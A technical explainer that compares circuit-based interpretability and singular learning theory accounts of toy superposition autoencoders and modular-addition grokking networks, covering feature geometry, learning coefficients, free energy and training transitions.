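# Toy superposition models and modular-addition grokking: circuit accounts and learning-coefficient accounts compared

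## Two small networks and two kinds of explanation

Toy superposition models and networks that learn modular addition are very small neural networks, which researchers train to study questions that are too hard to settle in large ones. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them a little at a time to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. The trained network can perform its task, but reading its weights does not explain how. In these two cases the task is simple enough for people to work out much of how the network performs it, and two schools of research have done so in quite different terms.

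Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network by finding the features it represents and the circuits that compute with them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's modern form to studies of image classifiers in the online journal *Distill*, from which Chris Olah and others developed the "Circuits" programme in 2020. Singular learning theory (SLT) is older and comes from Bayesian statistics. Its founder, Sumio Watanabe, studied models in which many parameter settings give the same function, and showed that the shape of the loss around the best settings governs how such models learn. Mechanistic interpretability researchers explain a network by identifying an algorithm and the weights that carry it out, while SLT researchers measure a number, the learning coefficient, and track it during training. Both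 groups have studied the same two toy networks, so we can ask whether their explanations complement each other, conflict, or cannot be compared.

### The superposition model

The first network comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or the gender of a word. Elhage and colleagues offered several working definitions without committing to any, but they assumed that networks usually represent a feature as a direction in the space of their internal activations. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated features. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only roughly at right angles, which causes some interference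 between them.

To show that this can happen, Elhage and colleagues built a case where they knew the features in advance. The input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature by stipulation. Feature i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network is an autoencoder, meaning that its task is to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. It first computes h = Wx, a list of only m numbers, with m smaller than n. Then it tries to rebuild the input as

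x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here b is a list of adjustable offsets, or biases, and the ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The i-th column of W is the direction that stands for feature i. Elhage and colleagues used the same matrix for input and output to make clear which direction belongs to which feature. The loss is the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by an "importance" that the experimenter sets.

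A hand-made example shows why sparsity matters. Take two features and a single hidden dimension, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the hidden value is 0.8. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives (0.8, −0.8), and the ReLU turns this into (0.8, 0), which matches the input exactly. The second feature works the same way with the sign reversed. If both are active at 0.8, they cancel and the network outputs two zeros. With S = 0.9, both features are active on only one input in a hundred, so the network can store two features in one dimension with little average error.

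Trained networks do learn such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues compared the network with a linear version that lacked the ReLU. The linear version kept the m most important features and dropped the rest, whatever the sparsity. The ReLU network did the same on dense data, but as the features became sparser it began to store extra ones, first in opposed pairs like the pair above and then in other geometric patterns.

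SLT researchers study a narrower version of the model. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) takes sparsity to its limit, so that exactly one feature is active in each input, gives all features equal importance, and keeps two hidden dimensions. With six features, the model has eighteen parameters, twelve in W and six biases. The feature directions can be drawn on paper, and many of the solutions are regular polygons.

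### The network that learns modular addition

Addition modulo p, or clock arithmetic, means adding two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37. A table with p rows and p columns holds every such sum. The experimenter trains a network on some of the entries and tests it on the others. Two kinds of solution fit the training entries: a memorising solution, which stores each answer separately and is useless on the rest of the table, and a generalising solution, which computes the rule.

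In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) set up tasks of this type at OpenAI for a range of operations, including addition, division and the composition of permutations. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, without digits or order, so the network could learn about a number only from the equations in which it appeared. They compared learning the rest of the table to solving a Sudoku. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half the table as training data. The network was a small transformer, the architecture behind language models. It reached near-perfect accuracy on the training half in under a thousand steps. On the other half it showed very little sign of learning until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly everything right. Power and colleagues used the term grokking for generalisation that occurs long after the network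 has fitted its training data.

The delay grows steeply as the training data covers less of the table. For permutations of five objects, with training data at around 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one further per cent of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent. With much more data, the two accuracy curves rose together. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training, more than halved the data needed compared with most other interventions that Power and colleagues tried.

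Most later work on modular addition follows one of two designs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with p = 113 on 30 per cent of the addition table, about 3,800 of its 12,769 entries. Their networks fitted the training data early and generalised after around 10,000 passes through it. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used a simpler two-layer network in which each hidden neuron squares its input, so that they could derive learning coefficients analytically. This difference in architecture matters when comparing a circuit found in one design with a learning coefficient computed in the other.

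### What a circuit explanation consists of

A circuit is a set of weights or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) split a circuit explanation into a "where" and a "what". The "where" is a part of the network that connects inputs to outputs. The "what" is an algorithm and a dictionary that translates the activity of specific neurons into the values of the algorithm's variables. The dictionary must be consistent, meaning that running the network forward a step and then translating gives the same value as translating first and then running the algorithm forward a step.

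Some of the evidence for a circuit comes from reading the weights. In the superposition model there is little else to do, because the entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is how much feature j leaks into the output for feature i. In modular addition, Nanda and colleagues found regular waves throughout the weights and activations, which suggested an algorithm that adds numbers by rotating around a circle. Such patterns are only suggestive, because a network can contain information that it never uses. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) therefore distinguish two tests in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. A probe, usually a simple linear formula fitted to the activations, shows whether a variable is present in them. An intervention changes the activations and shows whether the output depends on that variable.

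The most common intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses ablation to score circuits. Its faithfulness score is the share of the network's performance, above a fully ablated baseline, that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Suppose the network is right 95 per cent of the time, falls to 5 per cent with everything ablated, and reaches 86 per cent with only the circuit left. The circuit then recovers 81 of the 90 percentage points lost, a faithfulness of 0.9. Completeness is the same ratio with the circuit ablated and the rest of the network left intact, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Many researchers add minimality, the requirement that every part of the circuit contributes to its performance. *Evaluating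 Explanations* (2025), a philosophical study of such criteria, notes that they conflict with one another and that no circuit may satisfy all of them at once.

Researchers can also use a circuit to predict behaviour that they did not use to find it. Nanda and colleagues worked out their algorithm from a finished network, then used it to define progress measures, which change steadily while test accuracy still looks flat. They computed these measures at earlier points in the same training run. This is a stronger check than describing the finished network again, but the measures can be defined only after training because they depend on details of the final circuit, which differ from one network to the next.

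A circuit can pass the usual tests without being the only one that would. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for them to try every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed the logical function "one or the other but not both". They found many circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. Networks this small are weak evidence of how ambiguous the circuit for modular addition is, because that algorithm has to account for thousands of table entries.

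### The learning coefficient

SLT starts from a different picture of learning. In Bayesian statistics one does not look for a single best parameter setting w. One begins with a prior, a probability distribution φ(w) over all settings, and updates it as data come in. After n samples the result is the posterior, which is proportional to

φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)),

where Lₙ(w) is the average loss of setting w on those samples. (The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data. Squared error is of this form, up to a constant, if one assumes Gaussian noise of fixed size.) Settings with a high loss lose weight exponentially fast as n grows.

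In the models of classical statistics, each parameter setting gives a different distribution over the data, and any small change in the parameters has a detectable effect. Such models are regular, and with enough data their posterior shrinks to a narrow bell curve around one point. A model that fails either condition is singular, and neural networks fail both. In the superposition model, rotating all the columns of W by the same angle leaves the output unchanged, because WᵀW depends only on the columns' lengths and the angles between them. If the network ignores a feature, with a zero column and a negative bias, changing that bias to any other negative value also has no effect, because the ReLU still outputs zero.

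The learning coefficient measures how much freedom of this sort there is around a given solution. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by counting. Take a solution w₀ at the bottom of a valley in the loss, allow an excess loss of up to ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings that stay within the allowance. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and for small ε it follows a power law:

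V(ε) ~ ε^λ.

The exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient, or the learning coefficient for short. (In some cases the law has an extra factor, a power of log 1/ε, which changes the volume much more slowly.) A solution with a small λ is simple in the sense that the volume shrinks slowly, a large share of the settings near w₀ do almost as well as w₀, and specifying a good one takes little precision. Lau and colleagues also describe λ as the number of extra bits of information about the parameters needed to halve the error again once it is small.

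For a regular model, the exponent λ depends only on the number of parameters. With two parameters and the loss K(u,v) = u² + v², the settings with K below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. With d parameters, the region is a ball of radius √ε with volume proportional to (√ε)^d = ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Making the loss steeper or shallower changes the constant in front of the power but not the exponent.

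The loss K(u,v) = (u + v)², an example that Ji and colleagues use, also has two parameters but depends only on their sum. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Within any fixed neighbourhood of the origin, the settings with K below ε form a diagonal strip where u + v lies between −√ε and √ε. The strip's width is √2 · √ε, and its length hardly changes with ε. Its area is therefore proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2, the same as for a regular model with one parameter. Changing coordinates to s = u + v and t = u − v gives the same answer, because the loss becomes s², so s contributes 1/2 to λ and t, which is free, contributes nothing.

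λ is often, but not always, half the number of parameters that matter. Along a direction in which the loss rises only as the fourth power of the distance, the volume shrinks more slowly, and that direction contributes a quarter. Directions can also interact. Lau and colleagues give the example of the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both coordinate axes and has λ = 1/4 where they cross. The usual measures of a valley's flatness are uninformative at that point because they rely on curvature, which is zero there in every direction. Rewriting the same network in other coordinates can also change these measures, while λ stays the same under any smooth and reversible change of coordinates.

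"Simple" here means simple for a given model to implement, which can differ from what a programmer would call simple. Lau and colleagues built an example of the difference in reply to a critic of SLT. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x), where f₁ returns its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. At w = 1 the model computes f₁, and the loss rises as the square of the distance from that point, so λ = 1/2. At w = 0 it computes the lookup table, and moving away from zero changes the output only by an amount of order w⁸ and the squared error by w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. By this measure the lookup table is much simpler. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived. They suspect that the two kinds of simplicity are closer in real networks, where the weights act more like a program's source code than like a dial between two programs. That remains a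 conjecture, and it matters a great deal when comparing a memorised table with a rule.

### Fit against complexity

The learning coefficient matters to SLT because it decides how the posterior divides its weight between regions of parameter space. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its posterior weight, before normalisation, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most weight. A rough argument gives its size. A setting whose loss exceeds the best in the region by ε has its weight cut by a factor exp(−nε). Only settings with an excess of about 1/n or less still count for much, and by the volume law they fill a volume proportional to n^(−λ). The region's weight is therefore about exp(−nL) · n^(−λ), where L is the loss at its best point, and taking minus the logarithm gives

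free energy ≈ nL + λ log n + constant.

Watanabe proved the exact version, which has a further term in log log n that Chen and colleagues fold into the constant. The first term rewards fit and the second penalises complexity. The penalty can outweigh a difference in loss when there are few samples, but the difference in loss dominates once there are enough, because n grows faster than log n.

Suppose region A has a loss 0.01 higher than region B but a learning coefficient lower by 1, and ignore the constants. At n = 100, the higher loss adds 1 to A's free energy relative to B's and the lower learning coefficient subtracts 4.6, so A has nearly all the posterior weight. At n = 10,000, these terms are 100 and 9.2, and A has almost none. The two regions have equal free energy at about 650 samples. A shift of the posterior from one region to another as the number of samples grows is called a Bayesian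 transition.

If the two regions fit the data equally well, the first term cancels and the gap is the difference in λ times log n. Cullen and colleagues apply this to grokking, where a memorising and a generalising solution both bring the training loss close to zero. The solution with the lower learning coefficient should hold more of the posterior, and its lead grows with n.

None of this involves training time. In the formula, n is the number of samples, which stays fixed during a grokking run while the number of steps increases. A training run also has only one parameter setting at any moment, whereas a posterior is a distribution over all of them. A run's sudden move from one plateau or solution to another is a dynamical transition, so a theorem about Bayesian transitions does not cover it. Cullen and colleagues use λ to rank the two solutions, and explicitly treat the timing of the switch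 between them as a question about the optimiser's dynamics.

### Estimating the coefficient, and developmental interpretability

Exact values of λ are known for few models, so researchers usually estimate it. The method of Lau and colleagues starts from the trained parameters w₀ and takes a random walk around them, using stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step combines three small movements: one downhill, computed from a small batch of the data as in ordinary training, one in a random direction, and one back towards w₀, which keeps the walk from drifting to another solution. The estimate is the average loss along the walk minus the loss at w₀, multiplied by n/log n. It is low in a valley where most small moves barely raise the loss. In a parabolic valley, each steep direction adds about one half to the estimate, in agreement with the theory. For deep linear networks with up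 to 100 million parameters, the estimates were close to the known true values. Lau and colleagues had no true values for an ordinary image classifier, and they advise interpreting the estimates relative to one another, between networks that differ in only one respect. The estimate also depends on settings such as the step size and the strength of the pull towards w₀, so it is best distinguished from the theoretical λ.

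An estimate that can be repeated throughout training can be used to study how a network develops. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed a programme for doing so, named by analogy with developmental biology, which explains an organism by the steps through which it forms. The paper described mechanistic interpretability as usually studying the features and circuits of a fully trained network. Developmental interpretability would instead take transitions as its units and seek to understand the network's structure one transition at a time. One of the paper's two motivating examples was the superposition model, in which Elhage and colleagues had already seen the loss fall in sudden drops. The other was induction heads, components of language models that continue a repeated pattern and that form within a short stretch of training.

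The programme rests on the conjecture that most of what deep-learning researchers call phase transitions in training are phase transitions in the sense of SLT. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that the two are different things, and that physics has no notion of a phase transition for a single particle, which a single training run resembles. They expected a link because both depend on the geometry of the same loss. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the proposal and thought it among the most interesting in its field, identified this link as a missing piece. Exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so someone would have to extend SLT to the procedures people actually use to train networks. She also asked whether transitions should be central, since SLT might explain generalisation with or without them.

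The programme included circuit analysis from the start. The first phase proposed in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* was to finish analysing the superposition model, then take networks whose final circuits were already known, detect transitions during their training, interpret the networks mechanistically at those points and compare the findings with the final circuits. The proposal also listed ways the plan could fail. Transitions might be too rare to account for most of a network's structure, or too frequent to sort. Each transition might involve most of the network, or the structures formed in them might be too isolated from one another for researchers to understand the whole network from them. The hope was to improve AI safety by giving evaluators a reliable signal that something had changed inside a network, so that they would know when and where to look.

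The boundaries between the two schools have since shifted a little. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, an interview with Filan, Hoogland described developmental interpretability as one part of a wider effort to apply SLT to alignment. Another part studies how the geometry around a single snapshot of a network changes with the data. From the mechanistic interpretability side, Barez and colleagues list developmental interpretability as one of six orientations within that field. If that classification is right, the two schools are already one field, but their accounts of a given network may still disagree.

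### Three possible verdicts

The accounts are complementary if each answers a question that the other leaves open, or supplies an input that the other needs. Nanda and colleagues conceded that their progress measures came with no general criterion for predicting when a transition will happen. A learning coefficient does not identify an algorithm. Ji and colleagues observe that geometry alone cannot show which computation a change reflects, while circuits take a great deal of manual work for each task and each stage of training. These gaps make the accounts complementary only if one account fills the other's gap for the same network. If SLT cannot predict when grokking will occur either, then neither account explains the timing. Inputs are easier to check. The free energy formula compares regions of parameter space, which someone must first identify. In the superposition model, the list of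 regions consists largely of arrangements of feature directions, which is the kind of description that mechanistic interpretability provides.

The two accounts conflict if they predict different things about the same training run. Méloux and colleagues use a stricter definition, on which two explanations conflict only if they share both a goal and a way of simplifying the network but describe different computations. A circuit and a learning coefficient simplify the network in different ways, so by that standard they could hardly ever conflict. Predictions about a run are a fairer test. Suppose that on one account the generalising solution grows steadily from early in training, while on the other the network holds only a memorised table until a late, sudden jump. An ablation halfway through training would show which account is wrong. Two curves can move at different times without conflict.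 For example, an estimated learning coefficient can stay flat while a circuit grows, which is a contradiction only if someone claims that a flat estimate means nothing is forming.

The accounts are incommensurable if they share no measure by which to compare them. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, took the term from geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square have no common unit of length, and applied it to rival scientific theories. Here it would mean that nothing one can measure on a run bears on both accounts, so that any circuit could go with any learning coefficient. Each account might still be right about its own subject, but the two would hardly be complementary, because researchers could not use or check the findings of one in the other. This verdict is the easiest of the three to overturn, since one dependable link between circuits and coefficients would do it. Ji and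 colleagues propose a candidate. Removing a component and slightly displacing its parameters both change the network's predictions, and the divergence between the old and new predictions measures either change. The lookup-table example of Lau and colleagues is a reason to doubt that such a link is dependable, because there the learning coefficient is well defined but ranks the two functions in the opposite order to anyone who reads them as algorithms.

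## The superposition model as a question of feature geometry

Mechanistic interpretability researchers explain the superposition model by the arrangement of its feature vectors, the columns of W. The length of a vector shows how strongly the network represents that feature, and the angle between two vectors determines how much their features interfere. Elhage and colleagues found that in small networks, the arrangement with the lowest loss on a given kind of data was often a simple regular shape, such as a pair of opposite vectors or a pentagon.

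### Why the ReLU makes sharing worthwhile

It helps to begin with the linear version of the network, which never stores extra features. Its loss is, roughly,

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its vector. The first sum shrinks as the vectors approach length 1, and Elhage and colleagues call this gain the feature benefit. The second sum is the interference, which is zero only if all the vectors are at right angles. At most m vectors can be at right angles in m dimensions, and in the linear network the benefit of one more feature never outweighs the interference it causes.

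The ReLU changes this when features are sparse. Most inputs then have no active feature or only one, so the loss on inputs with a single active feature matters most. If that feature is at full strength, the loss becomes

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)².

If two vectors are more than 90 degrees apart, their dot product is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the interference adds nothing to the loss. If they are less than 90 degrees apart, the dot product is positive, but a negative bias can still push it below zero.

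A negative bias large enough to remove interference also suppresses weakly active features, as we can calculate for a pentagon. Neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.31. Suppose all five vectors have the same squared length L² and all biases equal b. For a fully active feature to produce no output at its neighbours, b must be −0.31 L². For that feature to come out as 1, L² + b must equal 1, so L² = 1.45 and b = −0.45. But a feature that is active at 0.5 then comes out as 0.28, and anything weaker than 0.31 disappears. Elhage and colleagues found a compromise in trained networks, which have only a slight negative bias, with the vectors' length adjusted to compensate.

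Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) proved in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that the mechanism works in a simplified setting, where each feature is either 0 or 1 and the network only has to show which ones are active. If the vectors are spread almost evenly and no two overlap much, a suitable negative bias recovers the right set with high probability, as long as the expected number of active features is at most of order m/log n, for n features in m dimensions. A guarantee that covers every possible set of active features allows only on the order of √m of them, even for the most evenly spread vectors. These theorems show that good weights exist, but not that training finds them.

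### When a network drops a feature

The network can drop a feature, give it a dimension of its own, or store it in superposition. To map where each happens, Elhage and colleagues studied the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's importance and the sparsity of both. They then compared the losses of three candidate solutions: W = (1, 0), which drops the second feature; W = (0, 1), which drops the first; and W = (1, −1), which stores both as an opposed pair.

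Suppose the network has no biases. Let p be the probability that a feature is active, and I the importance of the second feature relative to the first. Dropping the second feature gives an expected loss of Ip/3, because the average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. The opposed pair makes errors only when both features are active, which has probability p². Both outputs are then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6, so the expected loss is p²(1 + I)/6. The opposed pair therefore has the lower loss if p is below 2I/(1 + I). For a second feature one tenth as important as the first, this threshold is about 18 per cent.

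The loss of each of these solutions changes smoothly with p and I, but the best solution changes abruptly where two losses cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, and the networks they trained at each combination of sparsity and importance gave a similar map. They use "phase change" loosely to mean a discontinuous change. This one occurs as the data distribution varies, whereas a Bayesian transition occurs as the number of samples grows and a dynamical one occurs over training steps. They also worked with unlimited data, which corresponds in the free energy formula to an n so large that the loss term is much larger than the complexity term. Their phase diagram therefore shows which solution has the lowest loss, and a learning coefficient could only distinguish between solutions with equal loss.

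The same pattern holds for more features. With five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions, the trained networks stored the four most important as two opposed pairs at 80 per cent sparsity, and all five as a pentagon at 90 per cent. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a larger example, with 32 features in 8 dimensions at 95 per cent sparsity, where each feature is a tenth less important than the one before. The trained network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well.

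The boundaries of the map depend on more than sparsity and importance. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, again without biases, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. He found a further solution in which both vectors point the same way, with a length of about 0.71, so that the network blends the two features. By the arithmetic above, for equally important features this blend has a lower loss than W = (1, −1) once each feature is active more than about 57 per cent of the time. McGrath also found that some of the changes are gradual. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the diagrams and found that they look quite different with other activation functions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) advises interpreting the boundaries together with the feature distribution, the activation function and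 the training objective.

### Fractions of a dimension

To describe superposition more finely, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator measures how much all the features together use its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and a feature that the network has dropped has D = 0.

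For two opposite vectors of length 1, the denominator is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2. In a pentagon of unit vectors, each vector is at 72 degrees to two of the others and at 144 degrees to the other two. The squared cosines are 0.095 and 0.655, so the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, and each feature has a dimensionality of 2/5. The five fractions add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Fred Zhang, a theoretical computer scientist who also commented on the paper, explained that when the vectors are well spread out, the dimensionality roughly equals the leverage score, a quantity from linear algebra. Leverage scores always sum to the number of dimensions that the vectors span, so the fractions should add up in the same way.

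Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The dimensionalities clustered at particular fractions rather than varying smoothly, and each fraction corresponded to a shape. Features at 1/2 formed opposed pairs, those at 2/3 formed triangles, those at 3/4 formed tetrahedra and those at 2/5 formed pentagons. Some shapes combined smaller ones. For instance, five features in three dimensions could form a triangle with an opposed pair at right angles to it, which gives three features at 2/3 and two at 1/2. Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, the problem of how electric charges that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. They do so because the interference term acts as a repulsion between vectors of fixed length.

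Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged as a pentagon and made one of them rarer. At first, the other four vectors moved towards the rare feature's vector. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two pairs of opposite vectors, and the rare feature was no longer represented. Training often missed the best solution, especially with two hidden dimensions, so they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. They also remarked that six independent features will not form a hexagon, although three pairs of correlated features can. We can't infer from this what happens in the six-feature model of Chen and colleagues, where the features are not independent because exactly one is active at a time.

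### Wider networks

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was too elegant to carry over fully to real networks, and later studies of much wider models have found less of it. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) gave features different frequencies and varied weight decay to control how many the network stored. With strong weight decay, it stored only the most frequent features, and the loss depended on how common the missing ones were. When it stored all of them, the loss fell in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions m, for a wide range of frequency distributions. The explanation is still geometric, but it involves average overlap instead of polygons. When many more vectors than dimensions are spread out evenly, their average squared overlap is about 1/m. Four families of open language models followed the same rule. The experiment also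 shows that a training setting can change the amount of superposition without a change in the data.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, returned to equally frequent and equally important features, using 10,000 features with an average of 50 active at once. They found that narrow networks still dropped many of the features. Leaving out a feature adds a fixed amount to the loss, whatever the width. Representing it adds interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks with the width. Below a critical width, the network does better by representing only some of the features. Guo and colleagues derived that this width grows as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. For their experiment this is about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor.

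As the width increased, the share of features that the network represented rose continuously to 100 per cent. This is consistent with the abrupt change in the two-feature case, because below the critical width each individual feature's vector was either close to zero or of substantial length, with little in between.

### Recovering the mechanisms from the weights

In all these experiments the researchers knew the features in advance. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a general method could find the model's mechanisms from its weights and inputs. The method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. For each input it estimates how much each component contributes to the output, keeps only those that contribute most, and trains them to reproduce the network's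 output on their own. A further penalty favours low-rank components, which read from and write to few directions.

Braun and colleagues argued that the superposition model should be split into one component per feature, each consisting of the matrix W with every column except that feature's set to zero. When only one feature is active, the other columns make almost no difference. Standard matrix factorisations cannot find these components, because they split a matrix with two rows into at most two components, and the pentagon needs five.

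The method's components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the true columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 for five features in two dimensions and 0.996 for 40 features in ten. Their lengths were 89 and 94 per cent of the correct values. The two-dimensional case was also brittle and needed a change to the procedure that did not help in other cases. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the heavy interference between features in so small a space. They treated the biases as a single component that is always active, so the method did not break down the part of the mechanism that filters out interference.

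This is good evidence that the feature vectors are the network's working parts as well as a convenient way to draw it. It also puts the circuit explanation in parameter space, where SLT researchers work. A parameter component is a direction in that space that matters for some inputs and can be removed for others. The learning coefficient also depends on which parameter changes matter, but it averages over all inputs, so it does not show which feature a change affects.

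Interference is the remaining difficulty. The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are real weights, but most are by-products of features sharing dimensions and perform no useful computation. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such weights a central obstacle to moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to describing its circuits in general.

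### Jumps during training

Elhage and colleagues devoted only a short part of their paper to training, and described it as a detour. In one experiment, they tracked the dimensionality of every feature in a network whose features all ended up in opposed pairs. Some features stayed at one value and then jumped to another, or swapped places, rather than drifting towards 1/2. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. Elhage and colleagues compared the jumps to those between energy levels in physics, and suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many small jumps of this kind.

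In a second experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with six features and three hidden dimensions. The features were split into two groups of three, and those in the same group were always active together. The loss curve had several distinct stretches, and during each one the feature vectors made one simple geometric movement. By the end of the run, the vectors formed an octahedron, with features from different groups opposite one another. Other runs reached the same shape by different routes. Elhage and colleagues presumed that the route depended on which arrangement the network was closest to at an earlier stage.

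They did not explain why the stages come in the order they do. The phase diagram cannot explain the order, because sparsity and importance stay fixed during a run, so the best arrangement is the same at the first step as at the last. Importance cannot explain it either when all features are equally important. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports that, in a related toy model, the network learned features one after another in order of importance without superposition, but learned all 1,024 in parallel with superposition.

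There were two partial explanations. Elhage and colleagues pointed to earlier work in which networks first learn a linear approximation to their task, which fits the start of the six-feature run. McGrath found that the loss in the two-feature case sometimes has two separate minima, and suggested that the jumps are moves from one minimum to another. That could account for the plateaus, but not for which comes first or how long a run stays there. A network at a true minimum would also need something to move it away, such as noise from sampling the training data. Chen and colleagues later studied the order of the plateaus by comparing the loss and the learning coefficient of each.

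### What the network stores when data are scarce

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the superposition model on a fixed set of T examples instead of unlimited data. They used 10,000 features, each active one time in a thousand, and usually two hidden dimensions. They rescaled every example to length 1. With few examples, the feature vectors formed a confusing scatter, but the hidden vectors h = Wx of the training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network was storing data points instead of features, and each data point had a dimensionality of 2/T. Data points suit superposition very well because the network only has to reproduce one at a time.

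With many examples, the network represented five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Between these two regimes, from roughly 700 to 5,000 examples, neither plot showed a clear shape. In this range, the loss on new data rose and then fell as the number of examples grew, a pattern known as double descent. This happened even though the data contained no incorrect labels.

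Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, reproduced the three regimes, but in his networks the middle one ran from about 100 to 20,000 examples. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the difference. Jermyn also tested what determines when the network begins to store features. The threshold moved when he changed the sparsity, but not when he changed the weight decay. The networks began to store features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data. For features active one time in a thousand, that means about 10,000 examples, which lies between the two thresholds. The rule held less well for networks with more hidden dimensions.

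The number of examples T is also the n in the free energy formula (where n counts samples, not features), so the switch from representing data points to representing features seems a natural candidate for a Bayesian transition. The match is imperfect, partly because Henighan and colleagues trained their networks with an ordinary optimiser instead of sampling from a posterior. The formula also compares fixed regions of parameter space, whereas the polygon of data points depends on the particular training set and gains a corner with every new example.

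One of Jermyn's observations also shows why sample size should be distinguished from training time. As the dataset grows, networks shift from storing data points to storing features. But within single runs on intermediate-sized datasets, including one with 10,000 examples, he saw some networks briefly learn features and then lose them by the end of training.

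## Loss and complexity in the six-feature superposition model

Chen and colleagues used the version of the model with six features, two hidden dimensions and one active feature per input to study the order in which the arrangements appear during training. Every feature is equally likely to be the active one, and its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The model is small enough that they could work out the loss and learning coefficient of many arrangements, which they used to calculate which arrangement should be most probable under the posterior at each number of samples n. They then checked the calculation by sampling from the posterior, and compared the result with ordinary training runs.

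### A formula for the loss

With only one active feature at a time, the average loss breaks up into simple pieces. Suppose that feature i is active with value μ. The network's output for some other feature j is ReLU(aμ + b), where a is the overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ and b is the bias of feature j. The correct output is zero, so anything that passes the ReLU is an error. If b is negative, nothing passes until μ exceeds −b/a. Averaging the squared error over all values of μ gives

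(a + b)³ / 3a

when a is larger than −b, and zero otherwise. The active feature's own output also has an error. For a vector of length l and a bias between −l² and 0, its average square is

⅓ [(1 − l²)² − 3(1 − l²)b + 3b² + b³/l⁴ + b³/l²].

The loss L is the sum of all these terms divided by six, because each feature is active on a sixth of the inputs. Chen and colleagues derived similar expressions for positive biases, so they could calculate the loss of any set of weights exactly, without a dataset.

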